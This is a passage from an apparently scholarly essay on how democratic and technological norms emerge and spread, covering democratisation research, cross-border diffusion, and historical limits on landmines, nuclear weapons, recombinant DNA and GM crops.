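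Chile fits this pattern only loosely. Its politicians abolished the appointed senators in 2005, a year before Pinochet died. After mass protests in 2019 the country tried to replace the whole constitution, but voters rejected one draft in 2022 and another in 2023. Those votes do support the point that agreeing on a replacement is hard.

The figure of 66 per cent probably overstates how often outgoing elites designed the new system. Albertus and Menaldo classify constitutions by date, and they consider their rules cautious because the rules exclude some constitutions that old elites influenced. But the same rules include Mexico in 2000, whose 1917 constitution was written by revolutionaries and promised land reform and workers' rights.

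Inherited protections do not guarantee survival either. Albertus and Menaldo count five times between 1912 and 1973 when Argentina became democratic under an authoritarian constitution, and a coup followed each time. The democracy founded in 1983 did not inherit an authoritarian constitution and has lasted more than forty years.

They also read South Africa differently from Kadivar. In their account, the apartheid government largely controlled the transition and secured a place in a power-sharing cabinet, job protection for white soldiers and officials, and a veto for white minorities in some local decisions. They add that inequality later rose above its level at the end of apartheid. South Africa is their opening example but missing from their list of 122, because their definition of democracy requires the governing party to have lost power in an election. The two accounts are compatible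 if the movement forced the government to negotiate and the government then used the negotiations to limit its losses.

### Elections and effective rights

Competitive elections have survived in South Africa, but many of the people who fought for them have gained little economically, so whether the country counts as a success depends on what a researcher measures. *The Role of Ordinary People in Democratization* (Welzel and Inglehart, 2008) distinguishes electoral democracy, which requires only free and regular elections, from effective democracy, in which officials respect people's rights in practice.

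The measure of effective democracy is a freedom score multiplied by a score for control of corruption. The freedom score converts ratings of political rights and civil liberties by Freedom House, an American research organisation, to a scale from 0 to 100. The score for control of corruption comes from the World Bank and runs from 0 to 1. A country that scores 90 for freedom and 0.4 for control of corruption would therefore get 36. Between 1985 and 2000 the average freedom score rose from 51 to 72, but the average for effective democracy rose only from 37 to 44, so most of the apparent progress was in formal rights.

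The choice of measure also changes which explanation looks stronger. A country's level of development, measured by income, life expectancy and literacy, accounts for 35 per cent of the variation in a narrow measure of democratic institutions but 60 per cent in effective democracy. Welzel and Inglehart conclude that elites can set up elections almost anywhere, but rights become effective when people have the resources and motivation to demand them.

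Part of that difference may come from the index. Richer countries tend to have less corruption, so multiplying by a corruption score ties the result more closely to development. Corruption is only a rough guide to whether the police or the courts respect people's rights. The study measures resources and values, not protest, so it supports the broad claim that pressure from below matters but doesn't show what organised movements add.

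The distinction still helps reconcile some of the evidence. A pact can keep elections going for decades by limiting what they can change, as in Venezuela. That counts as a success in a study of survival but as a weakness in a study of effective rights. The evidence for long campaigns covers both outcomes, because Kadivar studied survival and *The Long March* measured how far democracy developed.

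### Would these countries have stayed democratic anyway?

Countries where people can sustain a campaign for years may already have what a democracy needs. Their citizens may be better educated or belong to stronger unions, and their rulers may be less willing to kill opponents. Any of these could lengthen a campaign and help the later democracy survive. Researchers can adjust for income and other things they can measure, but adjusting for trust between social groups or the character of an army is much harder.

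Czechoslovakia suggests that such conditions can matter more than the campaign. The mass protests of 1989 brought down Communist rule in about six weeks, yet democracy lasted, including in the two states that replaced the country in 1993. Welzel and Inglehart point out that its people already highly valued free choice and participation by 1990, and attribute this to the country's relatively advanced economy and schools. *The Best Chance for Democratic Success* (2023), a review of Kadivar's book, similarly criticises the book for not explaining why some countries with short mobilisations have had decades of democracy while others have not.

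The length of a campaign also depends on the government. A ruler can cut it short by negotiating early or by imprisoning every organiser. Kadivar's sample contains only countries that became democratic, so it leaves out long campaigns that ended in defeat. Even if long campaigns strengthen the democracies that follow, a movement that turned down an early settlement to build its organisation might end up with no democracy.

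The end of Communist rule in Eastern Europe allows a rough comparison, because the Soviet Union withdrew its protection from several governments at once, however organised their opponents were. Poland's opposition had been organising on a large scale since 1980, while Czechoslovakia had only a small dissident movement until the final weeks. Elections survived in both countries, but both also hoped to join the European Union, which gave their politicians a reason to keep to democratic rules with or without a strong movement.

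Poland and South Africa became democracies after long campaigns, but in 2018 Albertus and Menaldo named both among the countries where authoritarianism was creeping back. Polish voters removed the governing party in 2023, after years of protests against its changes to the courts.

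## How do norms spread from one country to the next?

After 1989, governments across Eastern Europe rewrote their laws to qualify for membership of the European Union, adopting rules that neither their citizens nor their rulers had drafted. Researchers who look only inside one country will miss this kind of influence. They may also conclude that a government is responding only to its own protesters when it is also copying a neighbour.

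In their *Introduction* to a book on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett distinguish four mechanisms of diffusion: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. *Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi, 2012) reviews the evidence for each.

### Four mechanisms

In coercion, a stronger state or an international organisation penalises a government for refusing a norm, usually by attaching conditions to loans or membership. Where coercion is at work, reform follows the offer and depends on how far governments believe it. Gilardi cites an estimate that the prospect of joining the European Union explained about 40 per cent of the differences in regulatory quality among post-communist countries. Conditions on loans have a weaker record. One researcher found no link between World Bank lending and pension reform, perhaps partly because lenders concentrate on the most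 reluctant governments. Bush (2011) argues that inducements from abroad also led countries to adopt quotas for women in parliament, a process she considers closer to coercion than many scholars had assumed.

Norms can spread through competition, when governments adopt a policy to attract or keep trade and investment. A country then follows its rivals rather than countries in general. For example, a country that mainly sells coffee to Europe is more likely to sign treaties protecting foreign investors if other coffee exporters have signed them, but not if steel exporters have. Competition can also raise standards. When California tightened its limits on car emissions, manufacturers had to redesign their cars to keep selling there. Companies that have paid for such changes have a reason to want equally strict rules at home.

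Learning means that people use results elsewhere to judge what a policy would do. The sign of learning is that countries adopt a policy after it seems to have worked elsewhere. For example, countries were more likely to sign investment treaties when the treaties seemed to have brought other countries more investment. People can also learn the wrong lesson. After Chile privatised its pensions in 1981, other Latin American governments credited the reform with a rise in savings that mostly had other causes.

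In emulation, governments adopt a policy because respectable states are supposed to have it, so they should adopt it whether or not it has worked elsewhere. Emulation is the hardest of the four mechanisms to demonstrate. Many studies measure it by counting earlier adopters, but Gilardi points out that other researchers have used much the same count to measure learning or competition. He and two colleagues tested for emulation indirectly, using health-care reforms in rich countries. If emulation had become the main reason for adoption as the reforms spread, evidence of success should have mattered less over time, but it mattered more.

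These mechanisms are compatible with either the populist or the elitist account, because both ministers and protesters can learn from a foreign government's success.

### Diffusion or a common shock?

Countries may adopt a norm at about the same time without copying one another, because the same event affected them all, just as people in a street put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. The statistician Francis Galton raised a related difficulty in 1889, when he heard a paper comparing marriage customs among different peoples. He objected that some of these peoples might have taken their customs from a common source, in which case they could not be treated as independent cases.

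Simmons and colleagues start from the assumption that governments choose policies independently, which researchers must disprove before they claim diffusion. For instance, cheaper transport and communications made it more costly everywhere to keep an economy closed, so governments could have opened their markets in the same years without watching each other.

To test statistically whether policies spread between countries, researchers usually start by choosing which ties might matter, such as a shared border, religion or export market. For each country, they average the previous year's policies of the countries it has ties with, giving closer ties more weight. They then check whether this average predicts the country's own policy after allowing for conditions at home. They also allow for each year separately, which removes the effect of shocks that hit every country equally but not of shocks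 that hit only some. A collapse in the price of coffee, for example, could push all coffee exporters towards the same policy, which could look like competition between them.

Documents sometimes prove that one country copied another, rather than both responding to a common shock. Gilardi describes a Venezuelan law that listed foreign tax havens. Its drafters had copied a Mexican law so closely that their text referred to the Mexican constitution, and they put Venezuela on its own blacklist.

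### Activists with allies abroad

Norms spread across borders from the bottom up mainly through the boomerang pattern, which Keck and Sikkink describe in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). Activists whose own government ignores or represses them send information to organisations abroad. Those organisations publicise it and lobby their own governments and international bodies, which then press the activists' government.

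Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Sikkink extended the idea in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999). Their "spiral" has five phases, and a country can stop at any of them. A government first represses its critics, then denies the charges and rejects foreign criticism as interference. As pressure grows, it makes concessions that it hopes will commit it to little. These give activists at home more room to organise and official promises to quote. The government may then accept the norm in law and, in the last phase, follow it routinely.

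Russia's suspension of the death penalty shows part of this sequence. When Russia joined the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, in February 1996, it promised to stop executions at once and to abolish the death penalty within three years. Executions continued for several months. In January 1997 the Council's Parliamentary Assembly warned that it might refuse to seat the Russian delegation if Russia executed anyone else. According to Checkel, pressure from the Assembly, the Council's secretary general and international campaign groups led Russia to suspend the penalty that spring. Russia also signed the treaty banning the death penalty in peacetime, but its parliament never ratified it. The suspension was still in force when Russia left the Council in 2022.

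In the spiral model's terms, Russia made a concession and then went little further. The first step of the boomerang was also weak, since Checkel found that Russian activists did little to press for the Council's norms and that the foreign ministry decided whether they could even attend meetings with Council officials. Most of the consistent pressure came from outside Russia, and the warning about the delegation was a form of coercion. A boomerang generally needs an ally that can coerce the government, because foreign campaigners have no more power to change the law than the activists who called on them. So a norm can have a movement's support and still reach the government as a demand from other governments.

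### Learning inside the state

Checkel's own research was on European norms on citizenship and minorities in the 1990s. A 1963 Council of Europe treaty sought to prevent dual citizenship. In a 1997 convention, the Council replaced this with a neutral position, which in practice encouraged governments to be more open to dual citizenship. It had also adopted a convention on the rights of national minorities in 1994.

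To find out how these norms reached people in Germany, Ukraine and Russia, Checkel asked officials, politicians and activists whether they knew of the European work and how they had heard of it. He then asked whether it had made them rethink the issue, which would suggest learning, or whether they saw it as a tool in political battles, which would suggest mobilisation. He also offered them other possible motives, such as outside pressure or worry about welfare spending, and compared their answers with what they and others had published. He checked how firmly each country's law and bureaucracy embodied an older idea of the nation, because he expected such ideas to hinder learning.

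He found both mechanisms in Germany. From 1992 a group of Berlin activists collected more than a million signatures for dual citizenship, and described Germany in their information sheet as "an international exception". Churches cited the Council's work in their own leaflets. Most of these campaigners already knew what they wanted and used the European norm to get it. But some newer immigrant activists were still working out their aims and changed them after they learned about the norm.

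A few politicians also seem to have learned. Some young Christian Democrats in parliament came to support letting children born in Germany to foreign parents hold dual citizenship until about the age of 18. They said that talks with churches and immigrant groups had influenced them. Ambition is an unlikely explanation, because their party's leader, Helmut Kohl, strongly opposed the idea. Many of their colleagues did not change their minds. Opponents of reform quoted the Council's 1963 treaty, and five rounds of parliamentary debate over three years ended in deadlock. Reform advanced only after voters replaced Kohl's coalition in 1998.

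Ukraine came closest to pure learning. Boris Tarasyuk, who ran a commission on joining the Council of Europe, and Petro Chaliy, a former academic in the president's office, did much of the work, and both were open to advice from the Council's experts. People who attended meetings with Chaliy recalled that he had been persuaded by argument. Ukraine defined citizenship without reference to ethnicity and gave minorities considerable cultural freedom. Campaign groups had little influence. Most were only four or five years old, some consisted of one person, and their leaders often preferred talking privately with friends in government over campaigning publicly.

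Coercion is an obvious alternative explanation, because the Council withheld membership for several years to make Ukraine accept its principles. Officials admitted to Checkel that this mattered. He replies that much of the learning happened in 1993 and early 1994, before Ukraine decided on closer ties with the West. That reply is only partly convincing, because Tarasyuk's commission existed to get Ukraine into the Council, so its members had an incentive from the start. Checkel's stronger point is that Ukraine treated its minorities more generously than Croatia or Latvia did, which suggests that a shared interest in managing minorities did not dictate the policy.

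In Russia, officials controlled the subject as tightly as in Ukraine, but Checkel found little learning among them. Many were holdovers from the Soviet period who already had a firm idea of Russia as a nation led by ethnic Russians. Moscow had made most of the important decisions in that period, so Ukraine inherited far fewer senior officials and had to recruit outsiders with fewer settled views.

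Russia began allowing dual citizenship in 1993, but Checkel argues that it used the policy to gain influence over neighbouring states where ethnic Russians lived. The Council revised its draft treaty to prevent this. A study that recorded only which countries permitted dual citizenship would have counted Russia as a case of the European norm spreading.

### Votes for women, 1890 to 1990

In *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship*, Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan (1997) studied when 133 countries gave women the vote between 1890 and 1990. They found that a country's internal political and organisational conditions had less influence on adoption over time, while its links with the rest of the world had more. This fits Finnemore and Sikkink's contrast between early adopters, which had strong domestic movements, and the countries that followed after 1930. States came to take women's suffrage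 for granted as part of national citizenship.

According to the National Park Service's *The Internationalist History of the US Suffrage Movement*, women in the early movements shared resources across borders, which helped them overcome hostility at home. Evidence on the movements is limited, and Teele (2020) points out in *Women & the Vote* that no good data exist for comparing the size of suffrage movements across countries and over time.

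Teele also offers a reason to doubt that later governments adopted women's suffrage simply because they accepted the norm. A colonial power or an occupying army imposed it in 28 per cent of countries. Imposition was the most common route in sub-Saharan Africa and in East Asia and the Pacific, where many countries adopted women's suffrage after 1940. Some of the apparent influence of the worldwide norm may therefore have been coercion rather than emulation.

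But coercion cannot explain everything that followed. Teele reports that every new constitution since 1950 that gave men the vote has given it to women on the same terms. Suffrage movements varied in strength across these countries, and most of the constitutions came from independent states. Turkey had given women the vote before 1950 without a mass movement. These cases fit the idea that governments had come to regard a male-only electorate as improper.

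The people who spread a norm may not be the people who created it. Women's suffrage began with movements in a few countries, and then governments, colonial officials and drafters of constitutions spread it to many others. In Germany, by contrast, churches and immigrant groups campaigned for a European norm on dual citizenship that experts and officials had written.

Because countries copy one another, a count of adoptions can understate the role of movements. Suppose 20 countries adopt a norm after long campaigns and 100 others later copy them without any campaign. Five-sixths of the adoptions would then seem to support the elitist account, although the 100 might have had nothing to copy without the movements in the first 20.

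### Why the fastest wave mostly failed

The attempted revolutions of 1848 spread faster than any other wave in the history of democratisation. Louis Philippe fell from power in Paris on 24 February. Protests began in Baden on 27 February, in Stuttgart on 3 March and in Munich on 6 March, and had reached Vienna and Berlin by 18 March. In *Making Waves*, Weyland includes the Seneca Falls convention on women's rights, which met that July, among the wave's distant effects.

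The results were poor. Rulers in central and eastern Europe made concessions in the spring but kept control of their armies and later used them to take back most of what they had conceded. Weyland finds substantial progress only in Denmark, Piedmont and, to a lesser extent, the Netherlands, where rulers reformed before they faced a revolution. By his averages, later waves were slower and achieved more.

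| Wave | Average delay before it reached a country | Average change in Polity score |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, 1847–50 | About 5 weeks | About +1 |
| Europe, 1916–19 | About 16 months | +4 |
| South America, 1974–90 | About 5 years | +11 |

Better communications should have made the later waves faster. Weyland's explanation is that in 1848 people decided whether to rebel as individuals or in small groups, with little information. They relied on two mental shortcuts, giving too much weight to a vivid event, the fall of a king, and assuming from that single case that their own ruler would fall as easily. Weyland (2009), in *The Diffusion of Revolution*, also considers pressure from a great power, the promotion of liberal ideas by more advanced countries, and rational learning. Rational learning is hard to reconcile with the dates, because crowds in Baden acted three days after the king's fall,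 when nobody could know whether the new French republic would last.

Mass parties and trade unions grew up in the second half of the century. Their leaders had better information and more political experience, and ordinary members tended to follow them. When revolution in Russia set off unrest elsewhere in 1917, party and union leaders in Germany and Austria tried to calm it because they thought a wartime challenge would fail. In late 1918, once defeat had weakened their rulers, they pressed for democracy and got it.

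By the 1970s, organised parties existed across the political spectrum and could negotiate with a regime. Latin American oppositions mainly followed the example of Spain, whose politicians had agreed on a transition to democracy. A negotiated settlement was less exciting than a revolution, so it inspired fewer hasty imitations. Oppositions also had several foreign examples to choose from, while in 1848 almost everyone had followed Paris.

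Weyland's argument refines the populist account. Pressure from below still drives these waves, but it achieves more when organised leaders can restrain protesters as well as mobilise them. Kadivar's finding that long campaigns produce more durable democracies is consistent with this.

Three waves are a small sample, though, and they differed in other ways. Germany and Austria had lost a world war in 1918, so their monarchies might have fallen even to an impatient crowd. The wave of 1830 was slower than the wave of 1848 but did no better on the Polity scale, although Weyland notes that the scores understate Belgium's progress and miss Britain's reform of 1832. This result fits his explanation, since mass parties did not yet exist in 1830, but it does not fit a simple link between speed and failure.

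Eastern Europe in 1989 is a bigger exception, as Weyland acknowledges. Communist governments fell within months of one another, and several countries became lasting democracies. The loss of Soviet protection was also a shock that all these governments shared. Protesters who copied their neighbours that autumn may have been as hasty as those of 1848, but this time most of the governments they challenged really were weak.

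## Who set the limits on earlier contested technologies?

Both movements and experts have helped to limit contested technologies. Such limits apply to armies, laboratories and companies, whose members usually understand the technology better than the public does, but campaigners with no technical authority still helped to bring about a treaty against landmines and to remove genetically modified food from European supermarkets. Scientists and strategists have also set limits that few people outside their fields had asked for. The four-part test from the first chapter helps to compare these cases by identifying who proposed a norm, who pressed for it, who decided on it and who keeps it in force.

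### Landmines

Anti-personnel mines explode when someone steps on them, sometimes decades after a war has ended. In the early 1990s the International Committee of the Red Cross estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month, most of them civilians. A 1980 convention restricted how armies could use mines but did not ban them.

In October 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They included Human Rights Watch, Handicap International and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation. Some of them knew the injuries at first hand because they cleared mines or fitted artificial limbs in countries such as Cambodia. The six asked for a total ban instead of better rules.

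Their first attempt failed. Governments met in 1995 and 1996 to review the 1980 convention, and because they decided by consensus, any of them could block a ban. In May 1996 they agreed only on tighter restrictions. Canada then invited governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa. When the meeting closed in October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the other delegations by asking them to come back and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Austria drafted the text. At the final negotiations in Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay, among other changes. The other governments refused, and they signed the treaty without the United States in December 1997.

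Price (1998), in *Reversing the Gun Sights*, argues that the campaigners against landmines taught governments to see their own interests differently. They publicised the injuries and built networks that included sympathetic officials. They attached the new norm to older ones ("grafting", in Price's term), for example by comparing mines with chemical weapons. They reversed the burden of proof, so that governments had to explain in public why they needed mines. Price thinks this persuaded some officials, and that other governments joined through emulation.

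The failure of May 1996 shows that the campaign was not enough by itself. The same campaigners, using much the same evidence, got their ban 19 months later, after a few governments moved the talks to a forum where no country had a veto. Jody Williams, who coordinated the campaign, gave those governments a large share of the credit. In Santa Clara University's *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, she describes the treaty as proof that "small and middle powers" can work with civil society. But few governments had shown interest in a ban before the campaign began.

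The treaty has no inspectorate, so campaigners have published yearly reports on compliance since 1999. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out. The norm still had some effect on the Americans, who stopped exporting mines in 1992 and have hardly used them since the Gulf War of 1991. Russia has laid them on a vast scale in Ukraine since 2022. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Giving up mines had been a small sacrifice for them while they did not expect to fight a land war.

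### The nuclear taboo

Nuclear weapons also provoked a mass movement, but the states that own them have never accepted a general ban on their use. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, argues that a taboo restrains these states instead, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first would be wrong. She distinguishes this belief from the fact that nobody has used the weapons since 1945.

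Few people held that belief at first. Shortly after the war, about 86 per cent of Americans surveyed approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Officials took some of the earliest steps towards a taboo. The day after the attack on Nagasaki, President Truman ordered a halt to atomic bombing and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he put the weapons under a civilian agency rather than the armed forces. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" as a category separate from conventional arms.

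President Eisenhower's administration wanted the opposite norm. Small "tactical" nuclear weapons seemed cheaper than large armies, and in October 1953 it adopted a policy of treating them like other munitions. That month the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that they must somehow "remove the taboo from the use of these weapons". For the next few years he argued publicly that the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons was false.

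Meanwhile a movement grew against him. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout far beyond the test area. Scientists had already found strontium-90, which can cause cancer, in milk products and animal bones. Groups such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain organised marches and petitions, and from 1957 some protesters trespassed on weapons sites or sailed into test zones. Western governments watched peace groups and withheld information about radiation. By the mid-1950s American polls had begun to show majorities against using nuclear weapons first.

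In May 1957 Dulles conceded that world opinion was not ready for the use of nuclear weapons in local wars. A year later Eisenhower told him that half of Americans, and as much as two-thirds of the world, opposed their policy of threatening massive retaliation. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing in 1958 and banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963.

These private records show that public opinion constrained Dulles and Eisenhower, but they don't show that either man shared it. Tannenwald describes their retreat as adaptation to pressure, and Dulles still expected opinion to change. In Checkel's terms, this was social mobilisation. Evidence of conviction is easier to find in the 1960s, when Robert McNamara and Dean Rusk, the secretaries of defence and state, privately regarded the use of nuclear weapons as largely unthinkable. Rusk later wrote that his country would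 have "worn the mark of Cain" if it had used them.

The movement can explain at most part of the taboo, because Dulles was already complaining of it five months before the test that set off the mass protests. An earlier campaign, the Stockholm petition of 1950, collected 500 million signatures. But a communist-led organisation ran it, and the Soviet Union had its own reason to discredit weapons that the Americans depended on more heavily, so the signatures are a poor measure of independent pressure. The movement of the later 1950s probably did more to stop Dulles from removing the stigma than to create it.

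Many scholars think prudence explains nuclear restraint without any taboo, because a state that attacks a nuclear rival risks retaliation. Tannenwald replies that the stalemate between the superpowers dates only from the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had formed. Deterrence also explains less well why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, since neither opponent had any.

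The political scientist Scott Sagan makes a better version of the argument, in which leaders hold back from using nuclear weapons because they fear setting a precedent that others will follow. He calls this restraint a tradition rather than a taboo. T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), adds that leaders worry about their country's reputation. Reputation is hard to separate from a taboo, because using the weapons would harm a country's reputation mainly if other people thought it wrong. But a leader can protect a reputation without sharing the belief behind it. Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger discussed using a nuclear weapon on North Vietnam, but on Tannenwald's reading they knew that other people's beliefs ruled it out.

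Tannenwald (2007) examined four occasions when American leaders considered using nuclear weapons, and concluded that the nuclear taboo repeatedly dissuaded them. She accepts that deterrence and chance also helped. She writes that the taboo might have developed quite differently, or not at all, if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

It is uncertain whether the public would still enforce this limit. *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*, the campaign group World BEYOND War's summary of survey research, reports that large numbers of Americans, sometimes a majority, seem willing to approve a nuclear attack unless they have vivid information about its consequences. But survey answers have no consequences for the people who give them, and the results don't show how people would react to a real plan for an attack.

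### Arms control

Agreements to limit nuclear arsenals owe more to experts. Political scientists use the term *epistemic community* for a network of recognised experts who advise governments on a problem. In the standard account, Peter Haas's *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), the members agree on how the problem works and how to test claims about it, and they share values and a preferred policy. Haas expects them to have the most influence when politicians face a technical problem they do not understand.

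Nobody had experience of a war between two nuclear powers. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that leaders therefore depended on theories supplied by a group of American strategists and scientists. Thomas Schelling, an economist, was one of the best known. Supporters of disarmament had generally assumed that fewer weapons meant less danger. The strategists thought that the danger depended on whether either side could gain by striking first. If both could still retaliate after an attack, neither had a reason to start one.

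A country with a good missile shield might be tempted to strike first, since it would have to stop only the few missiles that survived its attack. The other country, fearing this, would build more missiles. So a treaty that limited such defences could make both countries safer by keeping each vulnerable to retaliation.

Several members of the group joined or advised the Kennedy administration in 1961. They also met Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences and in smaller private meetings. Soviet leaders were not persuaded at first. When McNamara urged Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin to limit missile defences in June 1967, Kosygin objected that defence was moral and attack was not. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites. Adler traces the idea from the American experts to their government, then to the Soviet Union and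 the treaty. Writers on AI governance have drawn on his account, as a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum shows.

It is less clear how much Soviet officials learned. They may have accepted the American theory, or they may simply have wanted to avoid an expensive race against a richer country with better electronics. American leaders also hoped that arms control would help settle the future of divided Germany and slow the spread of nuclear technology to newly independent states.

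Public pressure also played a part. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) looks back on his studies of American protest from the 1950s to the 1980s, which found that protesters could put arms control, and sometimes a particular proposal, on the agenda. Eisenhower preferred his own ideas, such as the "Atoms for Peace" programme, but protest at home and abroad led his administration to prioritise ending nuclear tests. Once serious negotiations began, protesters had little influence on the details.

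Missile defence fits this division of labour. In 1968 and 1969 residents of several American cities objected to planned missile bases near their homes, and Nixon moved the planned sites away from cities. In August 1969 the Senate split evenly on whether to stop the programme. The strategists' theory explains why a treaty on missile defence appealed to American negotiators, while the residents helped make it politically difficult to build the defences instead. The public took little notice when the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

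### Recombinant DNA

Unlike the arms control experts, who proposed limits for governments, biologists in the 1970s proposed limits on themselves. They had learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning an experiment that might have put DNA from a monkey virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

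By 1973 a simpler method had made such work possible in many laboratories. Scientists at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would use DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. The letter had no legal force, but researchers widely observed it.

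In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under precautions that increased with the estimated risk. The more dangerous experiments required special laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into conditions for its grants.

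No movement had demanded any of this, though the scientists had motives besides caution. Lawyers at Asilomar warned them that they might be liable for accidents, and many of the scientists feared that Congress would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), criticises how narrowly they defined the problem. The organisers limited the meeting to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. By acting early, the biologists kept most of the control over the decision.

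They lost some of that control in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory there for moderate-risk experiments. Two of its biologists, Ruth Hubbard and George Wald, opposed it. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had often quarrelled with the university, held crowded public hearings. The city council halted the riskier experiments and asked a board of residents to study the question.

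Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the board, later told the story in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). The members were not specialists in the field, and they spent months hearing from both sides. In January 1977 they recommended that the research go ahead with somewhat stricter safeguards than the NIH required, and the council wrote their recommendation into law the next month. The federal rules applied only to recipients of federal funding, but the city's law also covered private laboratories.

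So the dispute changed the safety rules only a little, but it changed who made them and who had to obey them. Other towns passed similar laws, but scientists lobbied against bills for national regulation, and Congress passed none. As evidence accumulated that the risks were smaller than many had feared, the NIH relaxed its rules. Even some scientists had broken the rules. In 1977 it emerged that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco had worked with a ring of bacterial DNA before the NIH had certified it as safe.

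### Genetically modified crops

The same technique later produced genetically modified crops, which Europeans did not reject at once. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling purée made from modified tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and it sold well.

Two other events that year damaged the industry. In March the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. In the autumn American soya modified to survive a weedkiller began arriving in Europe mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not choose between them. Greenpeace and other groups protested at the ports.

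Governments were already uneasy about genetically modified crops in 1996, when nearly every EU member state declined to support the approval of a modified maize. The European Commission approved it anyway. Austria banned the maize early in 1997, and that April more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming.

British campaigners concentrated on the supermarkets. Iceland, a frozen-food chain, announced in March 1998 that it would remove genetically modified ingredients from its own products. Most of the large chains followed after newspapers took up the issue in early 1999, and so did the British businesses of Unilever and Nestlé. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the European Union had rules on labelling and tracing. The EU approved no new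 modified crop between October 1998 and May 2004, a halt that people called a *de facto* moratorium because no law had created it.

The sociologist Rachel Schurman, in *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (2004), explains the result partly by the structure of the food industry. A few chains sold much of the food, competed for shoppers' trust and gained little from modified ingredients. Campaigners could therefore succeed without a long boycott if they convinced a few managers that customers might go elsewhere. Once one chain had acted, the others had more to lose by waiting.

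Protecting European farmers is another possible explanation for the moratorium. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged it at the World Trade Organization, whose panel found in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. But protection does not explain why British supermarkets acted, or why governments accepted losses to European biotechnology companies such as Novartis and Zeneca. The comparison with the United States also favours the campaigners' account, because Americans ate the same soya with far less protest and their shops kept selling it.

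The norm has survived, with a large exception for animal feed. Since 2015 EU countries have been able to ban the growing of modified crops for reasons other than safety, and most did so that year. But European farmers continued to import modified soya for their animals, and meat from those animals needs no label. Replacing that feed would have cost far more than removing modified ingredients from foods such as biscuits.

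### What helped the norms win acceptance

The table applies the four-part test to all five cases.

| Norm | Who proposed it | Who pressed for it | Who decided | Who keeps it in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on landmines | Campaign groups | Campaign groups, the Red Cross and middle powers | Governments willing to sign | Member states, with campaigners reporting on them |
| Non-use of nuclear weapons | Officials, scientists and UN bodies | Protesters, non-nuclear states and the Soviet Union | Leaders of nuclear states, in each crisis | The same leaders, who fear retaliation and condemnation |
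| Limits on missile defence | American strategists | Strategists in and near government, with some local protest | American and Soviet leaders | Nobody since 2002 |
| Safety rules for recombinant DNA | Biologists | Biologists, then residents in Cambridge | The NIH and some local councils | Funders and safety committees |
| Limits on modified crops in Europe | Environmental groups and some governments | Campaigners and shoppers | Retailers, then governments | Retailers, EU law and national bans |

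No movement or group of experts set the limits alone in any of these cases. Movements had most influence where ordinary people could see the harm or felt it might reach them, as with amputated limbs, fallout in milk and food on the shelf. The harm did not have to be proven. Nobody had shown that the modified soya made people ill, but after BSE many shoppers did not trust the officials who vouched for it. Missile defence was harder to campaign against because the main argument was that defences could make people less safe, but the American protests grew when the missiles were due to arrive in the suburbs.

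Successful campaigners also made simple demands. Anyone could tell whether a government had banned mines or a shop had stopped selling modified food, so backsliding was easy to notice. Experts had more influence over questions of degree, such as how much containment an experiment needed.

Both routes were easier when few people made the decisions. The biologists at Asilomar made up a large part of a young field, and a handful of supermarket managers could change what millions of people ate. The landmine campaign faced far more governments, but its allies dealt with this by agreeing a treaty without the unwilling ones. That would have made little sense for missile defence, because a treaty without the Soviet Union would have been worthless to the Americans.

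How much each party had to give up to comply may matter most. Berg's colleagues gave up some experiments for a few months, and the shops changed suppliers. Where states would have had to give up a lot, they stayed out, made an exception or left when circumstances changed. This makes it hard to judge how strong the pressure was, since even a weak campaign can win a small concession.

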